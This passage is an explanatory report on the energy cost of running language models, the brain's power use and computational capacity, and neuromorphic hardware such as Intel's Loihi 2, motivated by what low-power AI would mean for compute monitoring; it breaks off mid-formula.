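# Neuromorphic and biological computing as a route to capable AI on very low power

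## What it costs in energy to run a large model

Neuromorphic computers are designed on principles borrowed from the brain, while biological computers use living neurons as the processor. Low energy use is a large part of their appeal. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas *Emerging tech* (Smolaks, 2025), a briefing for the data-centre standards body Uptime Institute, describes an industry that expects gigawatt-scale facilities to dominate AI. If capable AI could run on a small machine drawing tens of watts, far more people could own one. There would then be much less to track under compute monitoring, the proposal to oversee AI by tracking chips, data centres and the amount of computation they perform.

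How plausible capable low-power AI is depends on how today's computers use energy. A computer running a language model for one person uses most of its energy to fetch numbers from memory and to keep the chip switched on while it waits for them, and very little for arithmetic.

### Power, energy and tokens

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. A watt is one joule per second, so a 20-watt device uses 20 joules every second. A slow chip that draws little power can still use more energy on a job than a fast chip that draws more, because it takes longer. The usual measure for language models is therefore energy per token, the number of joules a machine uses for each token. A token is a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Data-centre operators often prefer tokens per second per watt. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that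 this is the reciprocal of energy per token, since tokens per second divided by joules per second is tokens per joule.

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. During training, the model makes predictions over a very large body of text, and an algorithm makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the errors. Inference is running the trained model with its weights frozen. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, put a training run at the time at about a trillion tokens and $10 million to $50 million of computing. Answering a query took under a second on a GPU (graphics processing unit), the highly parallel chip that runs most AI.

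*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases of inference. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. To produce a token, the chip turns the previous one into a list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by large tables of weights and adds up the products. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, the software picks one, and the process repeats.

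A large model's weights take up gigabytes, but the processor's own fast memory (SRAM) holds only megabytes. The chip overwrites the first layer's weights long before it reaches the last layer, so it must fetch all the weights again for the next token. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. The GPU must load all 140 gigabytes of weights for each new token, while the data stored about the conversation so far (the key-value cache) and other intermediate results come to less than 1.4 gigabytes. The cache grows with the conversation, so that proportion does not hold for very long ones.

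### Fetching a number and multiplying it

Mainstream computers follow a design named after the mathematician John von Neumann, in which one part stores data and another does the arithmetic, so every number must travel between them. This traffic, called the von Neumann bottleneck, takes time. It also takes energy, because sending a bit down a wire means charging the wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. *RPU*, a Harvard design study (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026), puts the energy needed to move data inside a memory chip at about 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre.

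Dally's talk included widely used energy figures for an older generation of chips. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers took 3.7 picojoules. Fetching one 32-bit number took 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from DRAM, the separate memory chips that hold most of a computer's data. Fetching a number from DRAM therefore used about 170 times as much energy as the multiplication.

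Both energy figures have since fallen. AI accelerators now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM mounted next to the processor to shorten the wires. Adiletta and colleagues cite 3.44 picojoules per bit for a recent generation, HBM3e. *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency* (2025) estimates 4.2. Ma and Patterson's rough figures for an HBM4 stack, 40 watts at 1,638 gigabytes a second, work out to about 3.1. Four picojoules per bit is a reasonable round figure, though slightly high for the newest parts.

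At 4 picojoules per bit, fetching an 8-bit weight takes 32 picojoules. Using it takes one multiplication and one addition. Adiletta and colleagues measured about 1 picojoule per 16-bit operation, including the chip's overheads, on a fully loaded H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia. The two operations therefore use roughly 2 picojoules, a sixteenth of the energy of the fetch. The gap is far wider on specialised chips. *Any-Rate* (2026), a paper on compressing weights, works with a published accelerator that performs 88 trillion operations per second per watt, or about 0.01 picojoules per operation. More efficient arithmetic alone would therefore save little energy for a model that serves one user.

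### A worked example

If the chip reads every weight once per token, the energy of reading is the number of weights, times the bits in each, times the energy per bit. *BitShare* (2026), another compression paper, uses exactly this formula. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 8-bit weights:

8 billion × 8 bits × 4 picojoules ≈ 0.26 joules per token

On 20 watts, a machine that spent energy only on memory reads could generate about 78 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads. The arithmetic would add about 0.016 joules per token at the H100's rate.

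The token rate depends heavily on the type of memory. Ma and Patterson's figures for LPDDR5, the low-power memory common in phones, imply about 7.4 picojoules per bit, which would cut the rate at 20 watts to 42 tokens a second. For weights stored on a flash drive, *SSD Offloading* puts the full energy of access at 110.8 picojoules per bit, which would cut the rate to fewer than three tokens a second.

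Quantization reduces energy use by storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the energy needed to read the weights but lowers quality somewhat. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found that the 4-bit version's accuracy was 3.8 percentage points lower on school mathematics problems. It was 1.3 points lower on a general-knowledge test, which is within the variation between runs.

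Another way is to leave most of the weights unread. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The technical notes *Kimi K2.5* describe a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them for each token. Its successor, *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, K3 has 4-bit weights and uses 16 of its 896 selectable experts for each token.

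The table gives the formula's results for these cases, assuming one user and 4 picojoules per bit. All the energy figures are calculated and cover only memory reads.

| Model | Weights read per token | Bits per weight | Energy per token | Tokens per second on 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 8 | 0.26 J | 78 |
| 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 4 | 0.13 J | 156 |
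| 1 trillion parameters, all active | 1 trillion | 8 | 32 J | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1.04 trillion) | 32.6 billion | 8 | 1.0 J | 19 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 104 billion | 4 | 1.7 J | 12 |

By this arithmetic, running a very large model on 20 watts does not seem absurd. But the machine still has to keep all the experts in memory, because the next token could need any of them. At 4 bits each, K3's weights occupy 1.4 terabytes, which would fill about thirty of the 48-gigabyte HBM4 stacks in Ma and Patterson's comparison.

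### What real machines use

Measured figures are much higher. Verma ran Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights on a single H100, one request at a time, and recorded 4.03 joules per output token, compared with 0.51 from the formula. Part of the difference is static power, which a chip draws even when idle. Verma's idle H100 drew about 69 watts, more than three times the brain's total power. Another part is the energy used to move data across the processor after they leave the memory. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) calculates that an H100 drawing its full 700 watts while streaming from memory at top speed uses 26 picojoules per bit, and Verma's result comes to about 31. At Verma's rate, the 8-bit example would need 2 joules per token, so 20 watts would produce ten tokens a second.

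The expected savings also shrink. In Verma's one-at-a-time tests, a version of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3 compressed to a format that normally uses 4 bits took 8.16 joules per token, against 12.85 for the 16-bit original. The saving was about a third, while the formula would predict three quarters. A mixture-of-experts Qwen3 with about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active used more energy (6.67 joules) than an ordinary Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters (4.70). Verma does not isolate the cause, though an underused GPU with a high static power draw would produce this pattern. Chung and colleagues found that, at small batch sizes, 8-bit weights used more energy than 16-bit weights in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, because of the extra conversion steps and an underused chip.

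Batching, which means serving many users at once, makes a GPU much more energy-efficient. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's current token, so a batch of 64 divides the energy for each read among 64 tokens. For Verma's Llama, energy use fell from 4.03 joules per token to 0.29 at a batch of 16 and 0.091 at 64, a 44-fold reduction. The last figure is well below 0.51 joules, the theoretical minimum for reading the weights for a single user.

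Batch size is limited because larger batches make each user wait longer for each token, and each conversation needs its own cache, which fills the memory. Sharing is also harder in models with experts, because different users' tokens use different ones. A machine that serves one person gets little benefit from batching. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether new hardware appears to be an improvement. The same device looks 44 times better against Verma's H100 at a batch size of one than at 64.

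The energy per answer also depends on the answer's length. Chung and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a newer Nvidia GPU, the B200, with large batches. An ordinary chat reply used 95 joules. An answer to a hard science question, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, used 2,192 joules, mostly because it ran to about 7,000 tokens instead of about 600. At 20 watts, the chat reply's energy would last about five seconds and the reasoning answer's nearly two minutes. The measurements cover only the GPU, which Chung and colleagues say accounts for 50 to 70% of a data centre's power.

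### What counts as neuromorphic

The word "neuromorphic" comes from the work of Carver Mead, a Caltech engineer who built the first silicon retina in the late 1980s. According to Stanford University's *Our Technology*, the central technique was to let the flow of electrons through a transistor imitate the flow of ions across a neuron's membrane. In *Neuromorphic electronic systems* (1990), Mead attributed the efficiency of this approach to using elementary physical effects directly as the steps of a computation, with information represented by the relative size of analog signals instead of a digital chip's exact ones and zeros.

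The meaning of "neuromorphic" has since widened to include digital chips and even software. *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies* (Muir and Sheik, 2025) still requires continuous real-time operation and sparse, event-based communication. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) accepts any brain-inspired hardware or algorithm that runs neural networks efficiently, but leaves IBM's NorthPole chip off its chart of the field's growth because neurons are not the chip's basic unit. Smolaks includes it. The broad sense is more useful for questions about energy. In that sense, neuromorphic hardware means chips that borrow from the brain by keeping memory and processing together, by computing only when a signal arrives, or both.

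The best-known feature of neuromorphic computing is the spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse. Units in a spiking neural network send each other spikes instead of the continuous numbers used in an ordinary network. In an interview for *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), the researcher Oliver Rhodes explains that this saves energy because neurons respond only to spikes, so the processor can sleep until one arrives. Engineers call this event-driven operation, and it does not strictly require spikes. Intel's Loihi 2 chip is event-driven, and the SpikingBrain project converts existing language models to spikes. But a standard language model uses all its active weights for every token, so event-driven hardware saves little energy on it unless the model is redesigned so that many of its signals are zero.

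Keeping memory beside processing reduces the von Neumann bottleneck. At Dally's figure of about 0.16 picojoules per bit for a small memory next to the arithmetic, the reads in the worked example would use 0.01 joules per token, a twenty-fifth of the HBM figure. Near-memory computing places ordinary digital arithmetic beside the memory that holds the weights, as NorthPole and Loihi 2 do. In-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the memory array itself, so the weights never move. (Ma and Patterson instead distinguish the two by whether memory and logic share one piece of silicon.) In-memory designs often use analog arithmetic, in which currents in a grid of memory cells perform the multiplications and additions. This is the feature closest to Mead's original idea. Living neurons combine all of these features.

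As of October 2025 Smolaks knew of no compelling high-volume application in which neuromorphic hardware beat the conventional alternative.

### Low power, compact, cheap per token

Claims about efficiency tend to conflate properties that matter to different people. Someone who wants to run AI unnoticed in an ordinary room needs a small machine that draws little power, while a data centre owner cares more about how much energy each token takes.

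Verma's H100 uses only 0.091 joules per token at a batch size of 64, but it draws 288 watts. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University, consumes 1 watt but has only 512 neurons. Intel's largest Loihi 2 system has 1,152 chips and 1.15 billion neurons in a box about 27 centimetres high that fits a standard equipment rack. Smolaks gives its consumption as 2.6 kilowatts.

A module of LPDDR5, the type of memory used in phones, draws 3 watts where a stack of HBM4 draws 40, but by Ma and Patterson's figures it uses more than twice as much energy per bit. Reading SRAM placed beside the arithmetic circuits takes far less energy than reading either, but SRAM takes up so much silicon that, according to Adiletta and colleagues, the chipmaker Cerebras needs four wafer-sized processors to hold a 70-billion-parameter model. Its competitor Groq needs hundreds of ordinary-sized chips.

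## The human brain: its power use and how much it computes

The brain keeps its memory beside its processing, as a chip full of SRAM does, but takes up far less room. Roughly 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections between them fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. How much more efficient this makes the brain than silicon depends on how much the brain computes, and plausible estimates of that differ by a factor of ten thousand.

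### Where the 20 watts go

The 20-watt figure comes from how fast the brain burns glucose. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, gives a median of 77 milligrams a minute for the whole brain in young adults. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules, so this comes to 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) puts the share in infants closer to 50%. Concentrating hard makes little difference. According to *The restless brain*, changes in brain activity often add less than 5% to the baseline.

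The human brain uses a similar amount of energy per neuron to the brains of rodents and other primates. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six rodent and primate species, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. A human brain uses more energy than a monkey's mainly because it has more neurons.

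The brain uses much of its energy to pump ions (charged atoms). A neuron constantly pumps out sodium ions to maintain a voltage across its membrane (the resting potential). When it fires, sodium rushes in, and a spike travels down its output fibre (the axon) to its junctions with other neurons (synapses). There the spike triggers the release of a chemical that opens channels in the receiving neuron, letting in more sodium. The pumps then have to push all this sodium back out.

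Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up these costs for rodents and estimated that spikes took 47% of the energy used for signalling, the effects on receiving neurons 34%, and resting potentials 13%. But they had assumed, from measurements on squid, that a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs. Later experiments on mammalian neurons found that it lets in only 1.24 times as much. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, therefore cut the spikes' share to 21% and raised the receiving neurons' share to 50% and the resting potentials' to 20%. These shares exclude housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out molecules, which accounts for between a quarter and a half of the total energy.

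Spikes still use so much energy that neurons must fire sparingly. Lennie scaled the 2001 energy budget up to the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and found that only 13% of the cortex's energy was available for spikes. This would let the average neuron fire 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. Replacing the squid figure with the mammalian one raises the average to just over 0.2 spikes a second. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once so that spikes used less energy, the average rose to 0.94.

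The brain is therefore event-driven in the same sense as neuromorphic chips, since a silent neuron triggers no work at its synapses. But silent neurons still use energy, just as an idle GPU still draws power. In Lennie's budget, maintaining resting potentials takes 38% of the cortex's energy, about three times as much as spikes.

Synapses are the other part of the brain's design that chipmakers would most like to copy. A synapse's strength determines how much an arriving spike affects the next neuron, so it works like a weight that does its multiplication where it is stored. By Lennie's figures, an average neuron in the human cortex makes 17,500 synapses. A single spike can therefore use thousands of weights without moving them from where they are stored.

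The brain uses far more energy to send signals than to combine them. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, estimated that long-distance communication in the cortex uses over 20 times as much energy as computation. In the 2021 journal version, they estimated that computation uses 0.1 watts and communication 35 times that. Chips similarly use much more energy to fetch a weight than to compute with it.

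### Carlsmith's estimates

The brain's energy use is not enough to work out how much it computes, because nobody knows how to count a neuron's operations. The most thorough attempt at an estimate is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation.

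Carlsmith did not try to find the least computation that could do a brain's work. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the task to planning a brick bridge by studying the only one that exists. Counting its bricks would give a number that is certainly enough, but a better design might use fewer.

He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation a computer would need to imitate the signals that brain cells send one another. The calculation goes as follows:

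1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. The average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second.
3. Imitating the effect of each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP. One FLOP is enough for a simple model that adds the synapse's weight to a running total, and the rest leaves room for complications.
4. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith estimates that this takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The top of that range is enough to model the ion currents in each cell, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. The brain's other signals, such as slow-acting chemicals, also seem unlikely to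 add much, because most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

The other three methods are rougher. The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already more or less do. The limit method uses the physics of energy, and the communication method compares communication within the brain to communication within a computer.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
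|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Synapses, firing rates and models of neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Hans Moravec's estimate for edge and motion detection in the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Minimum energy for erasing bits, at 20 watts | About 7 × 10²¹ at most |
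| Communication | Brain traffic compared with that of supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The agreement between some of these rows is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith describes some inputs to the visual-cortex estimate as "very made-up", and he did not check the communication estimate, which comes from the research group AI Impacts.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ below 10%. Within the mechanistic method, he finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger. Neurons are noisy and redundant, so imitating every one may be unnecessary, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. However, one very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has since argued for a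 lower figure than Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith attaches large caveats to his numbers. He is not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk may lean towards low estimates. The numbers also assume that somebody has written or trained the right software. They leave out memory and the speed of access to it, which is a serious omission for a question about low power.

### Operations per joule

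Dividing Carlsmith's range by 20 watts gives the brain an efficiency of 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, with 5 × 10¹³ for his central estimate.

Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion per joule. The specifications for the newer B200 work out to about 2.2 trillion per joule with 16-bit numbers and 9 trillion with 4-bit ones. The accelerator described in *Any-Rate* uses more specialised arithmetic and reaches 88 trillion low-precision operations per joule, which already exceeds the central estimate for the brain.

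But these are peak figures for arithmetic, and a chip serving one person runs far below its peak. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion operations per token, two for each weight. Verma's H100 used 4.03 joules per token with a single user, which is 4 billion operations per joule, or about 1/350 of the chip's peak. The table compares both H100 figures with the brain.

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Brain's FLOP per joule | Brain's efficiency relative to an H100 at peak | Relative to an H100 serving one user |
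|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.35 times | 130 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 35 times | 13,000 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3,500 times | 1.3 million times |

Silicon's arithmetic is already more energy-efficient than the brain at the low estimate of the brain's computation, but thousands of times less efficient at the high one. In the last column, the brain is more efficient at every estimate because fetching weights from memory takes silicon so much energy. The brain's 20 watts, spread over 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, come to 0.02 to 2 picojoules per event, which covers storing the weight, using it, sending the spike and keeping the cells alive. Fetching one 8-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory takes about 32 picojoules before any arithmetic.

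One weakness of the comparison is that it credits the brain with every operation a computer would need to imitate it. If an AI could get the same results with fewer operations, silicon would be closer to the brain in efficiency than the table suggests.

Memory capacity is a separate obstacle. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a single 2021 GPU could do as much arithmetic as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. About a thousand GPUs together could hold one brain-sized network. They could then run about a thousand copies of it at once, at up to a kilowatt each, but this is batching again, which does little for a single user.

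### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for one basic step of computing, which is erasing information. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states of the world to shrink, so the lost possibilities have to reappear in the surroundings as heat. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

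energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the formula gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, so 20 watts would power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

The limit method's figure comes from this. An ideal 20-watt computer could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs a second if each erased just one bit. Carlsmith lowers the figure to about 10²¹ for 8-bit arithmetic and about 10¹⁹ for current multiplication circuits.

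Landauer's limit is not a strict bound on the brain, because a computer that never erases information does not have to dissipate the minimum energy the limit sets for erasure. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) describes this approach, called reversible computing, which combines logically reversible operations with hardware that loses almost no energy as heat. Contemporary statistical physicists mostly regard it as a non-starter, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

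A bigger problem is that the brain seems to operate far above the limit. The 0.02 to 2 picojoules per synaptic event calculated above is about 7 million to 700 million times the minimum for one bit. Levy and Calvert likewise estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times as much energy as the physical ideal. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel points to biological systems that use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

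In another set of interview notes from Open Philanthropy, a physicist compares the method to using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. The physicist still finds the bound useful because it counters the view that the brain could be doing almost any amount of computation.

### Is the brain near the practical limit?

Cannell argues that most of the gap between the brain and Landauer's limit is unavoidable. He disputes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If Cannell is right, a 20-watt machine with human abilities would have to work much like a brain and would arrive only when chips had almost stopped improving. Otherwise, some future computer could do the same job on far less than 20 watts.

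Cannell first argues that a bit that uses only Landauer's minimum energy, about 0.02 electronvolts, is useless because noise flips it almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is 1%. He assumes a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the minimum. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, objects that a bit has to contain that much energy but does not have to waste it, because a suitable circuit could recover most of the energy when it erases the bit. Cannell answered that every conventional computer does waste it, as does the brain.

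He then treats the synapses as analog multipliers. The number of particles carrying an analog signal limits its precision, so matching an 8-bit multiplication takes about 100,000 charge carriers. Across the whole brain, this comes to 0.1 to 1 watt. DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's figure at about 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication and points out that nothing in physics requires the arithmetic to be analog. The thermodynamic minimum for the same multiplication done digitally is under 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell replied that real digital multipliers contain many switches and wires, each of which loses energy.

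The most disputed premise is about how much energy those wires need. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile must use at least one bit's worth of energy to pass a signal on. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 10 femtojoules with heavy error correction. Real chip wires fall in this range. At these rates, the brain's wiring would need about 1 watt, and the wiring and synapses together would need 1 to 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's actual power as 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

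Byrnes rejected the tile model, arguing that when a chip changes the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage changes along the whole wire together, so no stretch copies a bit from its neighbour and Landauer's principle does not apply. Another critic, posting as spxtr, found a counterexample in a catalogue. A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal loses 906 milliwatts as heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower bound. Both arguments appear in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports the results of a contest that Cannell helped to fund. The organiser had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but came out of the contest "much more skeptical" and judged the tile model probably invalid.

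Cannell also argues that the brain's size and slowness are efficient. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and axons carry signals at up to 100 metres a second, both about a million times slower than in a chip. Running the same circuits a thousand times faster would take about 10 kilowatts, and packing them into a much smaller volume would overheat them. The argument about speed is reasonable for a fixed energy budget, but the one about size is weaker because a small processor can pass its heat to a large radiator.

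His last premise is that the brain's algorithms are efficient too. People recognise objects in about 0.1 to 1 second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps between brain regions, and artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex. One commenter on DaemonicSigil's post replied that this evidence comes mostly from vision and doesn't support a general claim about reasoning. This objection seems right, because a circuit that is close to optimal for recognising faces can still be inefficient at proving theorems.

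Under questioning, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". Much of the argument still holds with that qualification. A computer far more efficient than the brain is thermodynamically possible, but engineers do not yet know how to make practical chips that recover their energy or move bits using almost no energy. Cannell expects better software and neuromorphic hardware to eventually reduce the power use of a brain-sized AI to about 10 watts.

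### The energy of an upbringing

The brain also learns on 20 watts. Over 20 years, that adds up to about 3.5 megawatt-hours, roughly a third of the electricity an average American home uses in a year. This is approximate because a child's brain does not draw a steady 20 watts. Jamadar (2025) notes that the brain's share of the body's basal energy use peaks in early childhood at up to half. Including the rest of the body, at the adult ratio of body to brain power, would raise the total to about 17 megawatt-hours.

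Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, reports that training the 405-billion-parameter version took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. At the chip's full 700 watts, that is 21.6 gigawatt-hours, or about 6,200 times the energy a human brain uses while a person grows up. This figure excludes cooling and the rest of the data centre.

Most of the difference comes from the number of examples. Meta trained Llama on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using an average of 5 joules per token. Cannell divides human experience into steps of a fifth of a second, each about long enough for one word or one glance. At 20 watts, the brain uses 4 joules per step, nearly the same as Llama's training used per token. But 20 years contain only about 3 billion steps, roughly 5,000 times fewer than Llama's tokens. A glance carries far more raw data than a token, so people may learn from at least as much information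 overall.

The human total is also needed again for every person, whereas developers can copy a trained model without limit. They would lose that advantage under Geoffrey Hinton's proposal for learning at low power.

A common objection is that the comparison leaves out evolution, which did much of the brain's training in advance. About 100 billion people have ever lived. Counting 3.5 megawatt-hours for each would bring the total to some 16 million times the energy of Llama's training run, even without including earlier animals.

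However, evolution cannot have supplied most of what an adult brain stores. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and so holds at most 6 billion bits, while Cannell estimates that the synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has room for a layout, some drives and rules for learning, but not for a list of synapse strengths. Evolution's closest counterpart in AI is the research that produced the model's design and training method. Llama's 21.6 gigawatt-hours exclude the energy used for that research, as well as the energy used by the human brains that wrote the training text. The objection therefore does not overturn the comparison, but the 3.5 megawatt-hours are only the energy used for learning by a system that already has a very good starting point. Finding that starting point could take far more energy.

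The brain proves that general intelligence can run and learn on 20 watts, in ordinary matter at body temperature. That is no basis for predicting when engineers will manage the same, and the brain is hard to copy. Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a single neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal. Chip designers have had to borrow the features they understand, chiefly sparse signals and memory placed beside the processing, without knowing whether those are the ones that matter.

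## A language model on Intel's Loihi 2 chip

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 combines near-memory computing with event-driven operation. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Intel and two universities ran most of a small language model on 24 of these chips. The model used about half as much energy per token as similar-sized models on a small GPU. A better-tuned GPU might eliminate much of that saving, and the power that idle chips draw would be a serious problem for a larger model.

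### How the chip works

Loihi 2, which Intel introduced in 2021, has 120 small processors called neuro-cores. Each core simulates up to 8,192 neurons and has its own memory, which holds the neurons' current states and the weights of their incoming connections. When a neuron's output is not zero, its core sends a message to every core that holds a neuron it connects to, and each receiving core looks up the connection weights and updates its neurons. The cores skip these steps when the output is zero.

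The messages can carry whole numbers of up to 32 bits instead of spikes, and the weights have 8 bits. All the cores must finish one time step before any can start the next, and the chip draws static power while they wait. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026), a paper on a simulator of neuromorphic energy use, cites published measurements in which static power made up 58 to 88% of Loihi 2's total power.

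One Loihi 2 chip supports about a million neurons and 120 million synapses, according to *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026). Intel says Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 of these chips, has 128 billion synapses. Hala Point has about 1% of the brain's neurons and 0.1% of its synapses, but draws up to 130 times as much power as the brain. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in 2025, is on a similar scale, with about 2 billion neurons.

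SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, instead simulates neurons in software on 152 ordinary ARM processors. In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) report that one chip holds over 150,000 neurons and draws 235 milliwatts with its processors asleep. The design allows for systems of up to 10 million processors, which would hold about 10 billion neurons and draw about 15 kilowatts when idle. On ordinary neural networks whose weights fit on the chip, SpiNNaker2 performed about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. Scholze and colleagues list 2.7 trillion for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, the small GPU board in the Loihi comparison.

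### A model without matrix multiplication

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to relate each new token to the earlier ones. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the new token and multiplies it by a key, another list that it has stored for each earlier token. Loihi 2 is poorly suited to this because the keys are part of the key-value cache, which can outgrow the cores' small, fixed memory. The cores also multiply incoming messages by fixed weights, whereas in attention both the query and the keys depend on the text. Oh and Lee note that the cores do not perform the kind of multiplication that attention needs.

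Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling*, designed a model that avoids the problem. Matrix multiplication ("MatMul") combines large tables of numbers and takes up most of a transformer's computation. Following an earlier model called BitNet, they restricted every weight in the large tables to −1, 0 or +1, apart from a shared scaling factor. The hardware then adds the inputs with a weight of +1, subtracts those with −1 and skips the rest. For example, inputs of 5, 2 and 7 with weights of +1, 0 and −1 give 5 − 7 = −2. In the model that ran on Loihi 2, about 35% of these weights are zero.

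Zhu and colleagues first tried to keep attention and restrict the queries and keys to the same three values, but training failed to converge. They suggest that a few unusually large numbers matter a great deal and do not survive the rounding. They therefore replaced attention with a simplified gated recurrent unit, a 2014 design that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. Leaving out the normalisation steps, the version for Loihi 2 computes the following for token t:

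fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ)

cₜ = τ(W_c xₜ)

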